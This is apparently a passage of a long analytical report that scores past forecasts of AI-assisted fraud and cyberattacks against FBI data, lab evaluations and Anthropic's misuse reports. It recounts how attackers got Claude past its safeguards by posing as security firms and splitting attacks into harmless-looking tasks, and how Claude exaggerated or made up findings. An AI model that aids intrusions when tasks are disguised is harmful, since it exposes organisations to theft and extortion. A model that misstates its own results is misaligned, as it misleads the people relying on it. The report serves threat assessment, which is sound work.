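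OpenAI was still holding back in June 2024, when it wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that GPT-4o, a newer model that could take in and produce speech, would also be limited to preset voices on general release. This restriction addressed Schneier's scenario more directly, because a model that can listen and reply could supply the conversation as well as the voice.

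### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first published a separate count of AI-related complaints for 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for about 2% of the million complaints the centre received that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The complaint category covers every kind of internet crime and every kind of AI, including chatbots that write to victims, so many of these complaints had nothing to do with cloned voices.

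| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 626 | $19 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million |
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money. In these schemes, criminals use AI to run thousands of slightly different text conversations, or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to endorse a fake investment. Some of the videos use cloned voices, but the FBI does not separate them. (Its breakdown by crime type also covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.)

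The report puts losses from family-emergency calls, which the FBI calls distress scams, at "over $5 million". It is unclear whether this covers all such calls or only those with AI voices. Either way, reported losses from calls that cloned a relative's voice were no more than roughly $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI total and 1/4,000 of all reported losses, even though this crime dominates public warnings about voice cloning.

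Schneier and Sedky correctly warned that criminals would use cloned voices on the telephone. Neither quantified the expected harm, and the FBI's figures do not show whether it is as large as the warnings suggested.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making fraud more damaging. Investment fraud, which tends to involve large losses, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Among investment fraud complaints alone, the average loss was $145,000 with AI and $119,000 overall, a gap of 22%.

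### Calls from the boss

Imitating an executive offers much more money per call. Losses averaged $224,000 in the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise, compared with $123,000 in all complaints of that type. The 135 made up about 0.5% of such complaints and 1% of the losses. The higher average may mean that AI helps criminals obtain larger payments, or that companies investigate large thefts more thoroughly and so discover the AI. With so few cases, one or two huge losses could also account for the difference. Some of the 135 probably involved AI-written emails and no voice cloning.

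In a typical attack of the kind Sedky predicted, an employee receives an email ordering a payment, then a call in the chief executive's voice confirming it. The call works because many companies taught staff to distrust email and confirm requests by phone. Staff are vulnerable when they accept an incoming call as confirmation. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) overstates the risk when it concludes that even calling back a known number is no longer reliable, because a cloned voice does not let a criminal answer somebody else's phone. He would also have to take over the number, for instance through a *SIM swap*, in which he persuades the phone company to transfer it to his own device. The FBI received only 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025.

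Criminals also imitate officials. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* mentions someone who impersonated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Some job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, and the FBI thinks they mostly want access to a company's computer network. The harm from such access would not appear in the reported losses from AI-related employment fraud, which were small, at $13 million.

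### Too low, and perhaps too high

The count misses victims who never complained and those who did not mention AI because the voice clone was convincing enough to go unnoticed. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. SecureWorld reports that when agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know they were being cheated.

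For these reasons SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor". But the figure may also include fraud that didn't involve AI. The FBI applies its AI label when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not investigators have confirmed that AI was used. A grandfather may assume he heard a cloned voice when the caller was a person doing a good impression over a poor connection. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme could also be counted, even if the criminals used no AI. The true figure is probably higher because so much fraud goes unreported, but the FBI's count doesn't prove that.

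Even a perfect count of voice-cloning scams would not measure how much harm cloning adds. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out in *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams* that the scams are not new and that cheap cloning makes them more convincing. Some of the people who paid a scammer using a grandchild's cloned voice in 2025 would have paid a human impostor anyway, and the FBI has no figures on AI scams from earlier years for comparison.

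Loss totals for older people do little to show whether voice cloning has increased fraud. Among people aged 60 and over, reported losses to romance and family-emergency scams, the category that includes the grandparent scam, rose by 50% between 2024 and 2025, from $389 million to $584 million. But the same age group's losses to internet crime of all kinds rose by 59%, so this category grew more slowly than the rest.

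## Code models and hacking ability

Most of the frauds in the FBI's count work by deceiving a person, but an attacker can also target the computer itself. This usually means finding a *vulnerability*, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, and then writing an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. Both tasks consist largely of reading and writing code, so once language models could program, their developers had to judge whether the models would also help people break into networks or write *malware* (malicious software).

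OpenAI made its first such judgment in July 2021 about Codex, a language model it had further trained on public code from GitHub. A descendant of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) concluded that the Codex models "at their current level of capability" did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They expected stronger models to bring further advances and said further study would be necessary.

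### What Codex could not do

OpenAI's researchers looked for anything that Codex did better than the tools attackers already had.

- They asked it for malicious code. It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write some of the parts.
- They asked it to find vulnerabilities, and compared it with scanners that check code against a list of rules. Even rudimentary scanners did better, and in no case did Codex give better or faster results.
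- They considered it for phishing, where it had no advantage over an ordinary language model.
- They consulted professional threat analysts and watched online forums. People there were keen to automate programming, but nobody mentioned using language models to write malware.

The researchers allowed for one possible exception, malware that keeps changing its own code to escape antivirus software.

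Existing tools were a sensible baseline for a skilled attacker. But a barrier to entry mainly keeps out beginners, and OpenAI did not report testing any beginners. Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex excelled at routine code that an experienced programmer can produce with little thought. Beginners find that code harder to write, so they might have gained more from Codex than a comparison with professional tools would suggest. Researchers could have tested this by giving harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty to two groups of beginners, one with Codex and one with only a search engine.

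The conclusion was probably right anyway, because Codex was weak at programming. It solved 28.8% of 164 short exercises on its first try, and its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation researchers added to a task. Five extra operations would therefore leave at most about one thirty-second of the original rate, and useful malware has many more parts than that.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned findings like these into risk ratings. Traditional safety assessments rely on engineers already knowing roughly what a system can do. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team first measured its abilities by giving it increasingly hard tasks and having an expert judge the results. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled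 with four. It did badly when several processes had to run at once, and it could not design a system made of many parts.

The team then rated each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). For example, they gave a rating of 1E, catastrophic but improbable, to the danger that Codex would help malicious people build weapons or aerospace systems. Under the team's rules, a 1E hazard was acceptable if management reviewed it. An equally severe hazard that was one step more likely would be "undesirable", and one that was two steps more likely would require the company to stop operations at once.

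The E rating depended entirely on what Codex could not yet do, so the team listed continuous testing as the way to check that it still applied. This is unusually good practice, because later readers can see what would make the judgment out of date. The team paid less attention to hackers, and its summary of the most pressing security hazards is about Codex accidentally giving honest programmers insecure code.

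### "Limited, incremental capabilities"

In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) said that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what was already possible with public non-AI tools.

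Part of the evidence was how the five groups had used their accounts, which was mostly to translate documents, look up public information, fix errors in code and draft phishing material. This is useful information about how hackers worked at the time, but it is poor evidence of the most GPT-4 could do, because OpenAI could monitor the groups' use and could describe only the groups it had caught.

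The rest of the evidence came from tests that OpenAI had published almost a year earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that outside security experts found GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough for the model to take in at once, but was poor at writing exploits for them and made things up. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities or moving around a network, and worse at finding new vulnerabilities. The report doesn't give the number of tasks or the success rates, so nobody could repeat the tests on a later model to see how much had changed.

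OpenAI already knew that a model might do more when connected to other software. The same report recommends testing models with the tools people will use alongside them. It also describes an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put GPT-4 in a loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself to other computers and acquiring resources. The report does not mention the security experts using a similar loop when they tested the model's hacking ability.

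In April 2024, two months after OpenAI's statement, the academic paper *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* reported that GPT-4, working as an agent, exploited 13 of 15 real vulnerabilities. All 15 were already public, but such flaws stay dangerous on any computer whose owner has not installed the fix. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 that became public after its training data ended, so it was not simply recalling old examples. The older GPT-3.5, several open models and two widely used security scanners exploited none of the 15.

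The comparison with the scanners favors GPT-4, because the researchers gave it a written description of each flaw, which a scanner can't use. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-4 succeeded only 7% of the time when it had to find the flaw before exploiting it, which is one success in a set of 15. Finding the flaw was still the main obstacle, as OpenAI had judged. But the new evidence contradicted OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at *exploiting* flaws.

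OpenAI did provide tools in its next test, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It gave GPT-4o 172 exercises from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The model had standard security software, which it could use for up to 30 rounds per attempt, and ten attempts at each exercise. It solved 19% of the exercises at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI rated the model's hacking risk as low. As of 2024, then, giving a model tools was not enough to make it competent at hacking unfamiliar systems.

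### Why agents changed the result

Early tests mostly asked whether a model could write or explain one piece of code. An agent can make a plan, run a program, read the error message and try something else. The Codex paper contained an early hint of how much this might matter. Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with one answer each, and 70.2% when it gave 100 answers to each and an exercise counted as solved if any of them worked.

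Hacking suits this approach because the attacker can usually tell whether a step has worked. It also involves long chains of steps, which make retries more valuable. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each step right half the time.

| Invented example: tries allowed per step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.4% |
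| 5 | 97% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% |

The model is equally skilled in every row. An evaluator who graded single answers would report a success rate of about 50% and might reasonably conclude that the model could never complete the attack.

These figures rest on three assumptions: the model can recognise failure, each new try has a fresh chance of success, and nobody notices the failed tries and locks the attacker out. The second did not hold for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that the model often began with a sensible strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but did not switch strategies when the first one failed. Repeating a failed strategy adds little to the chance of success, so agents became dangerous only when the models inside them got better at changing their plans. The third assumption depends on the defenders, and most tests have left them out.

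### How the verdict expired

Scores on hacking-competition exercises rose quickly in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that, on exercises of the kind GPT-4o had failed, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialized in programming, so the jump probably overstates general progress over those three months. The scores also cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because the exercises and conditions may have differed.

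OpenAI no longer described its models' hacking abilities as limited. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model might reach the "High" level in its safety policy. A model at that level can write working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

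The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw the same change in its own exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Competition exercises mostly test one skill at a time, so AISI also built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps together. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

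AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. In the test, staff had given the model access to the network and told it to attack, no defenders were watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to finish a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos solved that range in three of ten attempts.

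AISI's forecasts were also going out of date. The institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by almost six in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend.

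Some people thought the concern about Mythos was exaggerated. As Epoch AI, a research group, summarises their case, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast of damage. It does little to rescue the 2024 verdict, which was about what models could do. (Attacks by real criminals and states are the subject of the next section.)

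### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate office, management and research networks and many of the protections experts recommend. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI did not plant one in Zero Energy.

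AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The models began with a connection to the network but no login to its systems. AISI told them only to take administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. The details below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

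| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because there were only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78%, but that would hardly change the conclusion. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

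Simpler tests had shown little of this gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack exercises, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The tests differ in other ways, but a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If each of 32 steps works 94% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 14% of the time, and a model that also has to invent some of the steps will do worse.

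AISI's conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against helping hackers.
- Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
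- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' networks.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. An agent that succeeds by trial and error makes many failed attempts, which a security team might spot. Irregular found almost no progress in avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If avoiding detection is now the main limit, a company with people watching its network may be much safer than Zero Energy was. AISI has not yet published a comparable test with such a team.

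Other conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that AISI thought the models might do even better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, the kind of uplift many threat models depend on.

Safeguards also matter because ordinary customers do not get the version AISI tested. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would make the hosted product harder to misuse, but it would not affect anyone using a model with downloadable weights.

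AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the level above "High". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In September, Irregular had reached the milder conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if a network with a misconfigured router and no security staff does not count as fully hardened.

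The median cost of a successful run fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched about two months apart. At $168 per network, an attacker could afford to try many companies that would not have been worth weeks of an expert's time. A test of skill alone would miss this drop in cost, although the $168 leaves out the cost of getting around safeguards and of making money from the break-in.

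### Finding flaws before attackers do

In 2021 Chen and colleagues predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding vulnerabilities that depend on what a program is supposed to do, which rule-based scanners miss. This has come true. By December 2025 an OpenAI agent called Aardvark, which reads a program's entire code and proposes fixes, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software.

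In April 2026, Anthropic made the much larger claim that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them), some of them decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic held the model back from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let technology companies use the model to find and fix such flaws. Epoch AI puts the cost of the initiative at more than $100 million.

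Once a software flaw is found, it can be exploited or repaired, so it matters whether attackers or defenders find it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If attackers get the model first, they have 60 ways in. If the program's maker gets it first and repairs all 60, attackers who later use the same model will find almost nothing, because it tends to find the same flaws again. A stronger model may find the other 40, so giving defenders early access is most useful if it is repeated with each new generation of models.

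Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so Anthropic's figure of thousands of discoveries does not measure how much safer people are. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, and even GPT-4 could exploit most of the published flaws in the 2024 study. A surge of fixes could therefore leave organisations that update slowly worse off than before, while those that update promptly benefit.

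### Expired verdicts and old evidence

OpenAI's judgment of Codex held. It covered only the 2021 models, and nothing since has shown that they were good at hacking. OpenAI's evidence about beginners was thin, but its researchers said the conclusion might not apply to later models, and Khlaaf and colleagues explained why it might change. Anyone who cited the paper in 2025 as evidence that code models in general posed little danger was ignoring that caveat.

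The verdict on GPT-4's ability to discover new vulnerabilities fitted the evidence in 2024, but as a view of AI models in general it stopped being true during 2025. The verdict on GPT-4's ability to exploit known vulnerabilities was wrong when made, or at best untested. Putting GPT-4 in a loop with tools disproved it within two months, and OpenAI had described such a loop in its own report the year before.

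OpenAI also helped to extend the verdict beyond what the evidence supported. The tests were of GPT-4 in early 2023, but the summary at the top of the February 2024 announcement said that "our models" offered only limited capabilities. A reader could easily take this as a new finding about all the models the company sold. The observations of the five hacking groups were new, but the tests of the model's abilities were 11 months old. At the pace of improvement AISI estimated in February 2026, the latest models would be able to complete hacking tasks five times as long as tests of that age would suggest.

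## The UK's 2024 forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks, checked against events

On 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast of whether criminals and spies would use AI, and for which parts of their work. Laboratory tests leave those questions open because they measure only what a model can do. The forecast came a few weeks before OpenAI called its models' help to hackers limited and incremental. The NCSC belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ, so its analysts could draw on classified information as well as public research.

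The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at five stages of an attack over the following two years.

| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell hacking to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
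| Deception, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after entry | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this scale, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift". The NCSC put no numbers on the grades, so nobody can prove that a "moderate" should have been an "uplift". "Minimal" and "no uplift" are easier to contradict, and the NCSC used them only for making tools and for *lateral movement* (moving from one computer to the next inside a network).

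The accompanying text used British intelligence's standard terms for probability. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, mainly by helping attackers deceive people. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and highly likely to be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and money.

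The NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the forecast period. Its example of transformative AI was a system that could surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Nothing like that had arrived by January 2026, so the assumption held and does not explain the forecast's errors. The NCSC had made an exception for a sudden leap, but steady improvement in ordinary commercial models was enough to cause problems.

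### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Most of the public evidence about criminals using AI agents in 2025 comes from Anthropic, which could see what they asked its Claude models to do. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break in and move through the networks, and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000.

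The word "potentially" matters because Anthropic did not say how many of the 17 lost data or paid. It named no victims, and the ransom notes it printed were simulated examples.

Anthropic's accounts of how much Claude did alone also differ. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in that operation, and that the attacker had started from remote-access connections that were already compromised.

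The attacker's skill fits the middle column of the NCSC's table better than the last, which covers less-skilled attackers. Anthropic warned in its summary about criminals with few technical skills, but it called this operation sophisticated, and the attacker had given Claude a file of preferred methods. Klein also cited the case as one where a single sophisticated person did the work of a team. In resources, the attacker looks more like those in the last column, working alone and picking victims opportunistically. The NCSC had assumed that skill and resources go together, but that connection is weaker when an agent can stand in for a team.

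The case contradicts the forecast whether the attacker was a novice or a skilled criminal, because the forecast for lateral movement was "no uplift" for novices and "minimal uplift" for skilled criminals.

The same report describes a better candidate for a less-skilled attacker. From at least January 2025, a seller in Britain was offering *ransomware*, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic inferred from the seller's use of Claude that the seller could not build the encryption or fix faults without it, but someone who always asks for help may be able to manage without it. Anthropic did not identify anyone the ransomware had harmed.

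### An espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as exploiting a flaw or taking data. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes for every four hours, one operator could in theory supervise 24 break-ins at once. But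 Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming for instance to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything, so the real number would have been lower.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous the campaign was. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports one security consultant's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had commented on the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit established companies.

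The consultant's complaint is more serious than LeCun's, because without such traces hardly anyone outside Anthropic can confirm what happened, either here or in the extortion case. LeCun questions Anthropic's motive. Anthropic does benefit when governments worry about AI hacking, but it also had to admit that spies had persuaded its product to help them. The 80% to 90% figure is the weakest part of the account, because it depends on what counts as tactical work. The forecast's score doesn't depend on that figure, since Claude's help was more than minimal even if it did only half of the work.

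### The score in January 2026

| NCSC judgment in January 2024 | Score |
|---|---|
| Deception: uplift for all, most for the less skilled | Held |
| Researching targets: moderate uplift or more | Held, but probably too low for states |
| Taking data out: uplift for all | Held, with little evidence about the less skilled |
| Making tools: minimal uplift for organised criminals | Expired |
| Making tools: moderate uplift for the less skilled | Held |
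| Making tools: realistic possibility of uplift for the best states | Undecided |
| Lateral movement: minimal uplift for states and organised criminals | Expired |
| Lateral movement: no uplift for the less skilled | Undecided |
| Advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Held |
| Almost certain rise in the volume of attacks | Undecided |

The NCSC was right about deception, as the phishing experiments also suggest. Anthropic's August report gives another example, North Koreans who got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities to earn money for their government. North Korea used to train such workers for years. The ones Anthropic found seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet about 80% of their Claude use looked like everyday work in a job they already had.

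The NCSC also correctly predicted that AI would help thieves find what was valuable in stolen data. The extortionist used AI this way to set the ransoms.

The August report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude producing the code. The developer already had the skill, so Claude mostly provided labour. This case and the extortion case contradict the forecast of "minimal uplift" for capable criminals, but a few cases cannot show how much the average gang gained.

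The NCSC contradicted itself about less-skilled attackers. In a table, it forecast that AI would give them moderate uplift in making tools, but in the text it wrote that any limited help with malware would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. The case of the ransomware seller fits the forecast in the table but is evidence against the one in the text.

One case is not enough to score the forecast of a "realistic possibility" for the best-equipped states. Claude wrote attack code for the Chinese group, so the event happened, but a probability of 40% to 50% is compatible with either outcome.

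The lateral movement row was the forecast's clearest failure. In the espionage campaign, Claude worked out on its own which systems the stolen passwords would open. "Expired" is a slightly generous label for this estimate and the one about organised criminals' tools, because a two-year forecast should allow for the models of those two years, and both estimates failed within that period. They did fit the evidence of January 2024, when OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-4 no better than existing tools at moving around a network.

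On volume, the NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the number and impact of attacks, though the agency was assessing its own prediction. Far more software flaws were found in 2026, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A large surge before January 2026 is therefore unlikely, but a modest increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

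### Where the 2024 forecast went wrong

The NCSC's main mistake was to expect that attackers would get useful AI only by training their own systems on good data, such as a large collection of malware. Few attackers have such data, so it expected few to benefit.

The attackers Anthropic caught used a general model that a company had already trained to write software, among other things. The Chinese group connected it mostly to free, standard security tools. The attackers did not need to train a model themselves, so a shortage of malware to learn from was no obstacle. The NCSC partly anticipated this. It judged there was a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and noted that attackers could already use public models instead of building their own for simple jobs such as targeted phishing.

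### The forecasts to 2027 and 2028

The NCSC corrected most of this in its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. It now expected most attackers to use or adapt commercial and open models, and it moved its main concern from deception to the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", a more useful caveat than assuming no breakthrough. But it dropped the table, so readers have fewer separate claims to check.

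Two of the NCSC's predictions look good so far. It thought AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed available fixes, and the late-2026 attacks were largely of that kind. It also thought that rapidly changing malware would make attackers harder to track. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), analysts describe hackers who increasingly build new malware for each victim, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

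The riskiest prediction was that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". The espionage campaign four months later was only barely consistent with this, since the human share of the work had shrunk to a few minutes of approvals. An attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described to a conference in November 2026, needed even less from the attacker, who picked the target and gave the model very basic instructions to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The flaw was of a familiar type, so the attack hardly counts as advanced, but it fits poorly with the prediction that the people in the loop would need to be skilled.

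By December 2026, OpenAI's models had also taken over a hardened network unaided in the British government's laboratory test. The NCSC had called the *development* of such attacks unlikely. That prediction has already failed if "development" includes laboratory work. No public case yet contradicts it as a prediction about real attackers.

In November 2026 the NCSC extended its outlook again in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the outlook's boldest judgment, that it is "highly likely" someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their operations by then. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*,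 it had made a milder prediction earlier that year, that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

The ransomware forecast is about a particular event, but it is hard to score because "AI-powered" is ambiguous. It could mean malware that queries a model while it runs, which investigators could probably recognise. It could also mean malware that somebody wrote with AI's help, which already existed in 2025 and may leave no sign of how it was made. The ABC News headline *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) omits the uncertainty in "highly likely", which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that no such attack happens.

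### More attacks with "no new capability"

On 24 November 2026, three weeks after that forecast, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The post concerns software that companies use to attack their own systems and so test their defences. Criminals had begun combining this software with cheap open models, or with commercial models they paid illegal resellers to access. The damage ranged from outages to full compromise of victims' systems.

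Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes seemingly conflicting statements from the post. The officials wrote that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" and exploit no new weaknesses, but they also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability".

The two statements use "capability" in different senses. One refers to what an attacker knows how to do, which has not expanded, and the other to how much of it an attacker can do in a day, which has grown a great deal. The officials wrote that agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

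To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one organisation in ten has a single forgotten machine with a well-known weakness among many well-maintained ones. An attacker working by hand has time to try ten organisations a month and check 5% of the machines at each, whereas an agent checks every machine.

| Invented example | By hand | With an agent, same targets | With an agent, more targets |
|---|---|---|---|
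| Organisations tried per month | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Share with a forgotten weak machine | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of finding it | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Break-ins per month | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

The attacker goes from one break-in every 20 months to 20 a month, using the same trick. Persistence accounts for a factor of 20, and speed and low price together account for another factor of 20.

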